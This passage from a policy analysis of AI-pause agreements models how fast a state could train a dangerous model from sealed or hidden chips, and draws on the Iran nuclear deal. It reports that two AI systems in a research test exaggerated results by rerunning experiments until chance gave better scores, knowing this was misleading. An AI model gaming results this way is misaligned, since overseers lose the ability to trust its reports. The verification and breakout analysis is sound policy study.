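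If they are right, much of the progress in the historical record came from applying the same few discoveries at ever larger scale. A state with sealed chips cannot benefit from the switch to transformers a second time, so further cuts in its target compute have to come from new discoveries.

Better algorithms would also save proportionally less compute as the required training run got smaller. An algorithm that cuts a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP to a sixth might cut a run of 10^24 FLOP only to half. Because each year of progress would shrink the required run, a rate measured at the frontier would overstate how quickly the requirement falls, and the error would grow every year.

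Slower algorithmic progress at smaller scales would give little protection against a medium-sized stockpile but much more against a very small cluster. If yearly progress were sixfold for runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and declined steadily, on a logarithmic scale, to 1.5-fold for runs of 10^22, the target would fall 24-fold in two years instead of 36-fold. The state with 10,000 chips would then need about six months instead of 5.3. But it would take six years of progress, rather than just over four, to cut the target to what 16 H100s can do in a year.

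Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a more extreme possibility. Let A be the quality of the available algorithms and T the training compute, in suitable units, and suppose that:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until the developer gets more compute. A state with a tenth of its rival's compute would have a hundredth of its rival's maximum capability on this scale, however good its algorithms were.

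The evidence for scale dependence is only suggestive. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the trend by several orders of magnitude. The study also did not cover reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data seems to explain more easily. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concluded that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier.

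Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. That is about 2.5-fold a year, although progress should have been slow for such a small model if it depends on scale. It seems safest to assume that scale dependence makes progress slower than the headline rate for small stockpiles, but not slow enough to ignore them.

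### The rate under an agreement

All of these measurements come from years when companies were spending more on research and buying more chips, and an agreement would be designed to stop both.

The MIRI draft bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or would weaken verification. Scher and colleagues explain that if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to provide the same assurance. They also worry about sudden jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of average progress, and another such discovery might come with little warning.

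Under the draft, inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list. Scher and colleagues think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It would be hard to recruit many of the best into a secret program unnoticed.

A shortage of chips would slow research too. Developers currently use most of their research compute on experiments, and the benefits of some ideas only appear at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could make better algorithms harder to discover as well as less useful. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A proposed relying mainly on this effect. Governments would allow research to continue but heavily restrict the supply of compute, which the commenter thought would gain 15 to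 30 years in many scenarios.

A shortage of chips can't stop small experiments. At 40% utilization, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could perform 10^18 operations in about three minutes, as many as the largest experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used. Researchers who could not scale up would also have a stronger reason to look for methods that work at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past discoveries may have favored large runs because developers expected to have ever more compute. If so, a long freeze on compute could redirect research, and the remaining progress would be the kind that helps small stockpiles most.

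Secret work is another reason to doubt that research would slow down much. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that a state unwilling to let inspectors into its military data centers may also refuse them access to classified research. Even a state with no secret program would have trouble proving that it had none. Researchers could also move to countries that had not joined, and anything they published there would be available to everyone.

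Rules written for human researchers would be even weaker if AI systems could do the research. The agreement permits existing models to keep running, so a state might use some of them to work on algorithms while claiming they were doing something else. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden research from ordinary programming, which is much harder than confirming that chips are switched off. Barnett argues that governments should avoid creating AI systems that can do this research, because once they exist, restraint would depend on controlling how people use them.

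If the research ban held and chips were scarce, progress of 1.5-fold a year would be plausible, though no one has observed progress under those conditions. If the ban failed, threefold or more would be a safer assumption. If a government planned for 1.5-fold annual progress but the true rate was threefold, after five years it would overestimate the critical stockpile by a factor of 32. Barnett expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

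### Techniques that nobody is using

An agreement may slow the use of better algorithms without slowing their discovery. In Forethought's critique of Plan A, Tom Davidson argues that published but forbidden techniques would accumulate, giving a defector a shortcut by adopting them.

In the formula, y is therefore the number of years that research has continued, even if the models in use have not improved. Suppose that an agreement freezes the algorithms in use for five years while researchers triple algorithmic efficiency each year. A government that looked only at the permitted models would conclude that a state with 10,000 chips still needed 54 months to reach Grok 4's level. If the state used everything researchers had discovered by then, its target would be 243 times smaller and it would need 3.3 months.

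The state would probably get less than the full 243-fold gain, because improvements that work well separately often overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, efficiency rose 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold. A proportional shortfall, on a logarithmic scale, would reduce 243-fold to about 40-fold. Some techniques might also fail at a scale where nobody had been allowed to try them, and the state would have to use part of its compute to find out which. Even with a 40-fold gain, it would need only 5.2 months.

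Banning the research outright, as in the MIRI draft, means fewer of these unused techniques accumulate. But other governments would not know what a secret program had discovered, so they could not work out how far the critical stockpile had fallen. Publishing the research lets everyone calculate the danger but also gives them the techniques that create it. Sharing results only between the American and Chinese governments would not remove the problem. As one participant in the Plan A discussion observed, if both governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret.

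Davidson suggests that an agreement could favor algorithms that work well only on very large clusters. A small covert project would then gain little from stealing the best permitted methods. Developers could also design their software around specialized chips so that it ran badly on anything else. Neither measure would make a large sealed stockpile much less useful, particularly if it contained the same chips as the permitted data centers.

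A state may also know about a technique without being able to use it well. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that developers differed by up to a factor of 61 in the compute they needed for the same capability. That gap equals 3.7 years of algorithmic progress at a threefold rate per year. A state without experienced engineers could therefore need a far larger stockpile than the formula implies, while a state that had recruited them from a leading company might need no more than that company.

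### Chips that were never sealed

The same arithmetic applies to chips outside the stockpile. At 50% utilization, the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would take about 1,980 years to perform 5 × 10^26 operations, so they look harmless. But they would need only one year once algorithmic progress had cut the target 1,980-fold. That would take 4.2 years if the target falls sixfold a year, 6.9 years at threefold and almost 19 years at 1.5-fold. Assuming 40% utilization instead of 50% would add only a month or two at the sixfold rate and less than three months at the threefold rate.

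Memory would not necessarily prevent this. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP calls for a model with about 2 trillion weights, and training usually takes around 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 33 terabytes. Sixteen H100s have only 1.3 terabytes, but that is enough for a run 1,980 times smaller, which calls for about 46 billion weights and 0.7 terabytes. This assumes that better algorithms allow smaller models as well as shorter training. If even the better algorithms needed very large models, a limit on memory would still work after a limit on chips was no longer enough.

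A determined group could use 100 of these clusters together. Even if slow connections wasted half their compute, the group could finish the training run within a year once algorithms had improved sixfold a year for about 2.1 years, or threefold a year for about 3.4 years. The hardware would cost roughly $50 million at 2025 prices. Buying and hiding that many clusters might attract attention, but inspectors checking for broken seals would not detect them, because the chips would never have been in a sealed hall.

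Openly approved training would become a problem at about the same time. A run at the draft's legal maximum of 10^24 FLOP could match the original 5 × 10^26 FLOP after 3.5 years if algorithms improved sixfold a year, or after 5.7 years if they improved threefold a year. If inspectors failed to keep new algorithms out of these runs, governments would have to lower the maximum.

A sealed stockpile stops being the main concern once the critical stockpile is smaller than the number of chips a state could plausibly have hidden. At sixfold progress, the six-month critical stockpile falls to 6,900 chips after two years, about 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled compute in China. If a state still had that many undeclared chips, destroying its sealed ones would not stop it from reaching the target within six months. It would lose time only if its hidden chips took longer to start than the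 sealed ones.

After that point, control depends more on finding hidden hardware, restricting research and protecting model weights. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments can in principle still find hidden chips or repair a failed inspection system. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a few chips may be enough to run it, and governments would have to watch machines too small to matter under the original rules.

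A large stockpile would still give its owner an advantage. The efficiency gains that let a small cluster train a model at today's frontier would let a million chips train one well beyond it, at least where those gains apply at large scale. The million chips could also run many more copies of the finished model.

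## Using the stockpile to speed up AI research

A state that breaks out could use some of the released chips to run copies of a model it already has, and use them to develop better algorithms. The compute needed to train a dangerous model would then fall during the breakout.

### Copies of a model as researchers

Each copy would propose a change to the training method, write a program to test it, run the test and decide what to try next. In the earlier example, a server with eight H100s used the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 to generate about 50 long answers at once, at roughly 40 tokens a second each. A stockpile of a million H100s could therefore run about 6 million copies. Frontier models are much larger, but even if each copy needed twenty times as much hardware, the stockpile could run about 300,000 copies.

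The copies could start work as soon as the first servers were running. Slow network cables would hardly hinder them, because each server or small group of servers runs its own copies.

Running copies would leave fewer chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from Ryan Greenblatt, one of Plan A's co-authors:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

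If the copies supply all the labor, and twice as many copies do twice as much work, this formula implies that the state should use 55% of its research chips to run copies and 45% for experiments. While these chips are used for research, they contribute nothing to the final training run.

### Why the compute clock can mislead

Suppose that training a dangerous model would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP with the algorithms available at breakout. If the base-case state waits for its full stockpile, it starts training at month six and finishes at month 11. It could instead use the chips for research between months two and six, then train the model with the best algorithms it has found. In the table, the ordinary pace of algorithmic progress is threefold a year.

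| Research speed, months 2–6 | Target compute at month 6 | Month the model is finished |
|---|---|---|
| No research | 5 × 10^27 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary pace | 3.5 × 10^27 | 9.5 |
| Twice the ordinary pace | 2.4 × 10^27 | 8.4 |
| Five times the ordinary pace | 8 × 10^26 | 6.8 |

If AI research moved at five times the ordinary pace, the state would finish the dangerous model after the stockpile had performed only 2.8 × 10^27 operations, including those used for research. Another government might have correctly calculated that the stockpile could not perform 5 × 10^27 operations before month nine, but by then the model would have existed for two months.

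Even matching the ordinary pace would be an achievement for this state. A whole industry set that pace, and OpenAI alone was using an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while the state in the base case runs an average of half a million during the ramp. Its AI researchers would have to be very good to go much faster than the industry did.

### How research speed depends on compute

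Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how long countries would have to respond if a rival secretly broke an agreement. Gan assumes that:

pace of progress = research productivity × (research compute)^0.5

If the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace, and a stockpile ten times as large makes research about 3.2 times as fast. This square-root relationship is an assumption rather than a measured result.

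The AI Futures Project expects compute to matter more. Forethought reports the project's estimate that ten times the compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. If speed follows a power law in compute, the estimate corresponds to an exponent of about 0.7.

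| Increase in compute | Training arithmetic | Research speed, Gan | Research speed, AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10× | 3.2× | 5× |
| 100-fold | 100× | 10× | 25× |
| 10,000-fold | 10,000× | 100× | 625× |

The feedback loop doesn't explain the difference. In Gan's formula, if the number of chips stays constant over time, a tenfold larger stockpile makes every stage of progress 3.2 times as fast, so the whole intelligence explosion speeds up by the same factor.

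A more likely explanation is that extra chips can run AI researchers as well as experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, a company with ten times the compute but no new researchers would progress 2.8 times as fast. If AI copies did all the research, ten times the compute would also run ten times as many researchers, and progress would be ten times as fast. In practice, many copies would duplicate one another's work. If ten times as many copies got only 3.2 times as much done, progress would be 5.3 times as fast. Gan's rule is therefore close to the case in which people still do the research, while the AI Futures Project's is closer to the case in which AI has replaced them.

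Under either rule, destroying chips slows research less than it slows training. Once every chip is running, losing 90% of the stockpile makes training take ten times as long but research only three to five times as long.

The quality of the saved model could matter more than the number of chips. Gan assumes that research productivity rises tenfold between a model that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A state with the weaker model would need 100 times as many chips to compensate under the square-root rule, or 27 times as many under the AI Futures Project's rule.

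### The dry tinder argument

In Forethought's critique, Davidson applies the fivefold rule to Plan A's buildup of data centers, and compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry tinder. The argument has four premises:

1. The deal pauses software progress around 2030, when an intelligence explosion is about to begin.
2. Total compute keeps growing, by about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.
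3. Each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.
4. The deal may collapse while the new data centers are still standing.

If all four hold, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks after a collapse in 2033, and a day or less after a collapse in 2040. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to start one, and each would have a reason to go first if it feared that another was about to.

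The growth figures come from Plan A's projections, in which compute grows about fivefold a year at first and more slowly after 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates about a 50% chance that such a deal breaks down or badly degrades within ten years.

How much this counts against Plan A depends on what would happen without the plan. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the deal could create a new danger.

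The third premise is the weakest, at least when Davidson extends it to a 10,000-fold increase. One reader objected that more chips can't speed up some research, because researchers must wait for one experiment to finish before designing the next. Suppose such waiting accounts for 10% of a year-long explosion. Speeding up everything else 25-fold would shorten the year to 50 days, and speeding it up 625-fold would shorten it only to 37. The deal would still have made the explosion much faster, but the extra compute built after 2033 would make little difference.

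A sealed stockpile doesn't grow, so the second premise fails. The state also has to restart the chips after breaking the seals. The other premises can still hold. The state may have saved a model that was close to starting an intelligence explosion, and its sealed chips would survive a collapse of the deal. An explosion after a breakout could then be faster than one at the time of the deal, but only because of better software, such as forbidden techniques accumulated since then.

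Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how long research would take with a fixed stockpile. Gan assumes that going from automated machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses all human scientists takes 18 months if compute doubles every six months. If compute stayed at its starting level, it would take about 32 months. Ten times as many chips would cut this to 10 months. With a saved model halfway along Gan's capability scale, it would take about 8 months with the original chips, or 2.4 months with ten times as many. These times exclude the bring-up delay and the ramp, and they depend on the 18-month figure, which Gan took from an AI Futures Project scenario. They are still much longer than the days or weeks in Davidson's argument.

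### The reply, and the case for fixed hardware

To address this problem, the AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes placing data centers where a rival could destroy them, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call mutually assured compute destruction. Forethought adds that the chips would need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep working. If the threat is credible, a state would lose the chips before it could use them to speed up AI research.

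Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation is supposed to deter nuclear attacks, but here it could deter a country from punishing a cheater, because the country would lose its own data centers in return. It would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. Davidson suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval, which would remove the hesitation but make a false alarm disastrous.

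Davidson leans toward the alternative of banning new chips and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. A state that broke out would then have much less hardware to speed up AI research with, and governments could still allow more hardware later if they decided that was safer. If they let hardware grow first, reversing course would mean destroying data centers and factories that had become enormously valuable.

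Fixed hardware also has drawbacks. More compute lets developers choose designs that are less efficient but safer, such as large models that reason in text people can read. Davidson calls this a big advantage of Plan A. Better algorithms are also more likely than chips to leak to secret projects. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall.

Whether governments banned new chips would also affect how much a sealed stockpile matters. If the world's running compute grew 10,000-fold, a stockpile sealed in 2030 would be a tiny part of the total by 2040. If governments banned new chips, the stockpile would keep its share of the world's compute, and software progress would steadily reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model.

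### Tests of AI researchers

The stockpile could speed up AI research only if AI models are good enough at doing it. The essay *My Takeaways From AI 2027* sets out the usual skeptical argument. Smarter researchers can use compute more efficiently, but they still need compute for experiments to find out which new algorithms work. Adding AI researchers without adding chips for experiments would therefore bring diminishing returns. A breakout eases this constraint by releasing chips, but the state must still divide them between running AI researchers and running experiments.

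Recent tests suggest that poor judgment is also a problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two AI systems tried to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each system had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. After an adjustment for how much its technique slowed training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 found nothing useful.

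Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they noted in their own records that this was misleading. Newer models that already had information about the human method did better but still did not match its results, so carrying out a good idea was difficult too.

With the stockpile, the state could make many more attempts. If the GPUs in the experiment were H100s, a million of them would supply 3,000 GPU-hours about every 11 seconds, enough for some 240,000 such attempts a month. Even rare successes could be valuable at that scale, but only if the state could identify them. People could not check 240,000 misleading write-ups a month, so the state would need automatic tests that the models could not game.

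A study by Kirgis and colleagues, described in *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers gave the resulting papers scores of two and one out of six, both clear rejections. Among other failings, the agents were bad at abandoning approaches that weren't working and at judging what was good enough to publish.

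METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI ability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were still improving exponentially on some tasks, especially those with answers a computer can check.

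Much algorithmic research has a checkable answer, such as how long a program takes to train a small model to a set standard. Yet *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which compares the pace of discovery across several fields, found no clear acceleration in the public record of algorithmic improvements up to August 2026. One of its seven data series tracks a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which AI systems had contributed five improvements that made up a fairly small share of the total progress. Reports of software vulnerabilities, by contrast, had risen sharply. The public record of algorithmic improvements may miss a lot, since AI companies have good reason to keep their best algorithms secret.

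### Evidence from inside the companies

Between August and October 2026, METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

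Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier pace when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

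Tadepalli disputes how much AI contributed to the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more compute for experiments, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. If so, restricting research compute would slow AI-assisted research considerably, and a state that unsealed a large stockpile would gain more than it could from an AI workforce alone.

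Another sign of automation is The Decoder's report that GPT-5.6 Sol further trained a smaller OpenAI model by itself, with only loose instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still places the GPT-5.6 models below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

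These findings are compatible with the failures in the tests, because Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested models working alone, whereas Anthropic's models work with skilled people who choose the projects and reject bad results. A state would presumably have some skilled people too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's estimates that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. If AI sped up algorithmic research by the same factor in the earlier example, the state would finish its model at month 8.7 instead of 9.5.

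That gain of less than a month is based on the models of late 2026. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. Forecasts that change this quickly make any date uncertain, but which saved models a state has will depend heavily on when an agreement begins. If it began after such AI existed, a state that had kept the weights could run it on the first chips it unsealed.

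## Setting a limit on stockpile size from the time needed to respond

Negotiators would have to run these calculations in reverse, starting with the time other governments need to detect and stop a breakout, then finding the largest stockpile that could not do a dangerous amount of training in that time.

### From a response window to a number of chips

Suppose governments want 12 months to respond, and the target is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated training compute for Grok 4. With the base-case delays, a stockpile performs 8 × 10^21 operations per chip by the end of month twelve, so:

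limit = 5 × 10^26 / (8 × 10^21) = 62,500 H100-equivalents

This is the critical stockpile for a 12-month response window. At 2025 prices, that many H100s would cost about $2 billion. The table gives the limits for other response windows and how much lower each would have to be after two years of algorithmic progress.

| Response window | Limit today | After two years at threefold a year | After two years at sixfold a year |
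|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 million | 440,000 | 110,000 |
| 6 months | 250,000 | 28,000 | 6,900 |
| 12 months | 62,500 | 6,900 | 1,700 |
| 24 months | 25,000 | 2,800 | 690 |
| 36 months | 15,600 | 1,700 | 430 |

The limits for short windows depend heavily on how the state stores its chips. If the chips stay racked in a powered hall, with a one-month delay and a two-month ramp, the three-month limit falls from 4 million chips to 500,000, while the 12-month limit falls only from 62,500 to 50,000.

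The limit has to cover every chip the state could use for training, whether or not it is in the sealed stockpile. This includes hidden chips, and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled compute in China is about ten times the 12-month limit. The limit also has to cover chips that run permitted models, unless slow network links or hardware locks prevent them from training. Capping sealed chips at 62,500 would do little to limit training if the same state had a million unlocked chips running chatbots.

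The limit would also double to 125,000 if only half of the accumulated compute could go into one model, or fall to 6,250 if the state could start from saved weights with 90% of the necessary training already done.

### Keeping the limit up to date

If the limit stayed unchanged, governments would soon have less than 12 months to respond. With threefold annual progress, a state with 62,500 chips could match the original target's capability in 6.7 months if it started after one year, and in 4.7 months if it started after two. With sixfold annual progress, those times would be 5.3 and 3.3 months.

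To keep the full 12 months, the parties would have to remove two thirds of the remaining chips every year if progress were threefold a year, or five sixths if it were sixfold. They could instead set the first limit low enough to last until the next review. If they reviewed the limit every two years and expected threefold progress a year, they would start at 6,900 chips.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends updating compute thresholds as algorithms improve, so that they still cover high-risk training. The MIRI draft would give this job to a technical body but leave changes to the agreement itself to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. If a lower limit needed both countries' consent, either could block it. They could avoid this by agreeing on a schedule of automatic cuts that only a joint decision could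 relax, but they would then have to guess how fast algorithms would improve.

The choice of response window is also partly political. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept, not a finding from seismology. Daley also points out that discovering a forbidden training run comes too late to serve as a warning if someone has already copied the finished model.

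### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is the best-known agreement designed around a breakout time. Negotiators set limits on Iran's centrifuges and uranium so that it would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs.

The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a summary of the framework reached in April 2015, gives the main numbers:

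| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | about 19,000 | 6,104, with 5,060 enriching uranium |
| Low-enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg |
| Breakout time | 2 to 3 months | at least 1 year, for at least 10 years |

The final text, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), kept the limit of 5,060 enriching centrifuges for ten years and the 300 kg limit for fifteen. All 5,060 had to be IR-1s, Iran's oldest and weakest type.

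The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* estimates a breakout time of 6.8 months with 9,000 centrifuges, 10 months with 6,104 and a year with 5,060. Each case comes to about 61,000 centrifuge-months, so one can work backward from a desired breakout time to a limit on centrifuges. For a breakout time of a year, dividing by twelve gives about 5,080, almost exactly the 5,060 the deal allowed.

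A limit on centrifuges alone would not have been enough, because a country that already has low-enriched uranium can skip part of the enrichment process. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry’s Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) quotes a description of this uranium as "stored enrichment work." Saved model weights similarly store training that a state would not have to repeat, but they are harder to control. Iran could ship its uranium abroad or dilute it, and inspectors could weigh what remained, but a government that deletes a model can't prove that it has no other copy.

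Iran also kept its surplus centrifuges. The deal required it to store them at Natanz under continuous monitoring, along with pipes and electronics removed from the enrichment halls. Iran could take out a stored IR-1 only to replace a broken one. This arrangement was close to a sealed stockpile and drew the same objection. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, Iranian officials said they were ready to reinstall the dismantled machines swiftly if the other parties broke their commitments.

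The objection became stronger once Iran had better centrifuges. In *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, Misztal and Ruhe (2022) of JINSA, an advocacy group critical of the deal, estimated that reviving the deal and storing the surplus machines again would give a breakout time of only 4.8 to 6.5 months. But the Institute for Science and International Security, founded by the former weapons inspector David Albright, also concluded that storage would no longer preserve a 12-month breakout time, according to JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges*. The Institute recommended measures such as destroying the advanced machines.

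Breakout estimates for Iran varied for reasons that would also apply to chips. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* lists how quickly Iran could reconfigure its centrifuges, how many would break, how fast it could install more, and how much uranium it would waste. For a sealed stockpile, the equivalents are how long the state takes to get the first chips running, how many chips are dead, how fast it can bring more online, and what share of the compute doesn't reach the final model.

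Even a long breakout time can leave other countries little time to act. According to an analysis for the Washington Institute, getting a second round of uranium samples and explanations from Iran would take at least another month, leaving three or four months for other countries to act. Disputes over what counts as a violation could use up those months. Iran might also have exceeded its limits gradually, a strategy called "creep-out" in the analysis. A state could do the same with chips by keeping a few from each new shipment.

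### Where the comparison with uranium fails

The amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb does not shrink every year. If that amount had fallen by a factor of three each year, keeping the breakout time at one year would have required cutting Iran's 5,060 centrifuges to about 560 after two years and to less than one after eight.

The deal restricted research on better centrifuges because Iran could still use them to shorten its breakout time. Those restrictions were due to loosen. Under a leaked plan described by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Iran would have installed advanced centrifuges after about ten years, reducing its breakout time to a few weeks or less. An AI agreement has to deal with both better hardware and a fall in the amount of training compute needed.

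The nuclear target was also well understood. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its standard quantity for one bomb. No comparable figure exists for a dangerous AI model. A better AI model can also speed up research on the next one, whereas enriched uranium does not help a country enrich more uranium faster.

Capacity limits also protect other countries only while the limits remain in force. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran later expanded its nuclear program. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that by November 2024 Iran's breakout time had fallen from more than a year to a week or less.

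### A breakout time of two to three years for AI

A September 2026 proposal would apply the Iran deal's method to an AI pause. It would set limits so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from the best permitted model would need at least two to three years to reach gravely dangerous AI. That includes AI that could improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological weapon attack.

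Governments could lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips or by withdrawing the most capable models. The author suspects that, at the September 2026 pace, companies were only one or two years from fully automated self-improvement, so a two-year breakout time would require undoing some progress. The author's instinct is to destroy the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models at the time. But governments could not withdraw openly available models, which were only six to eight months behind, so most of the added time would have to come from limiting chips.

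The authority running the pause could adjust both limits. If someone leaked a much more efficient training method, the authority could order the best permitted model destroyed and fall back to a weaker one. If someone released a powerful model openly, the authority could reduce the number of chips each party may hold.

The two-to-three-year figure includes a safety margin. The author wants at least one year to respond, and would rather plan for three years and get one than plan for one and get four months. In the base case, planning for 36 months instead of 12 lowers the limit from 62,500 chips to 15,600. The lower limit would still leave 12 months if the true target were a quarter of the estimate. This margin is thin because Grok 4 took at least five times as much compute as most of the Claude models released in 2026.

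Such a long window also gives algorithms time to improve after the breakout. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a state could wait until month 25, adopt the newest methods and train for the remaining 11 months. Preventing this would require a limit of about 4,600 chips instead of 15,600. Accounting for the same rate of progress lowers the 12-month limit only to about 48,000 chips.

### Gan's shrinking response window

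Gan considers a pause in which two countries, one six months behind the other, stop improving their models but keep adding chips. If the country that is behind secretly resumes development, its catch-up time is the number of months it needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. The leader has to complete its response within that time.

Catch-up initially takes 12 months, twice the original lag. The follower makes much of its early progress by learning from the leader. As the gap closes, it has less left to learn, and then has to rely on its own slower research.

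In the main example, each country's compute doubles every six months during the pause. Neither country's models improve, but the follower could do more research if it cheated. Catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start, but too slow a year later.

Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time, cheating and cooperating have the same expected value. Maintaining that chance costs more as the response window shrinks. After 18.9 months, the window drops below 6.9 months, and from then on the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating.

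That date depends on the inputs:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Gan describes the inputs, including the starting catch-up time, the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, as illustrative, and says there is no evidence to guide the choice of some national values. The growth rate, a doubling every six months, is better supported. It is slightly faster than the seven-month doubling that Emberson found, although Emberson's figure comes from years without a pause.

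Deterrence in this model is also limited, since a state that cheated despite a 32% chance of timely detection would succeed 68% of the time. Overtaking the leader's frozen model may not be decisive, however. In Gan's calibration, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

The number of sealed chips does not grow during a pause, so the window would shrink mainly because of algorithmic progress rather than compute growth. Gan's doubling every six months is fourfold growth a year, between the threefold and sixfold rates used above. If better algorithms had the same effect as more chips in Gan's equations, cooperation would last until roughly month 23 with threefold progress a year, or month 15 with sixfold. With 1.5-fold progress, it could last until nearly the end of the pause.

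Sealing would also delay both sides. The follower would have to restart its chips before it could use them to catch up, and the leader would have to restart its own before it could respond. If each restart took two months, the delays would cancel out.

### Destroying the chips instead

Destroying a stockpile prevents its owner from restarting it, but the owner may be able to buy or make more chips. Suppose that a state has no chips when it breaks out, but controls factories already making p H100-equivalents a month, and that each new chip starts training three months after production. The number of working chips then grows steadily, and the accumulated compute grows with the square of time:

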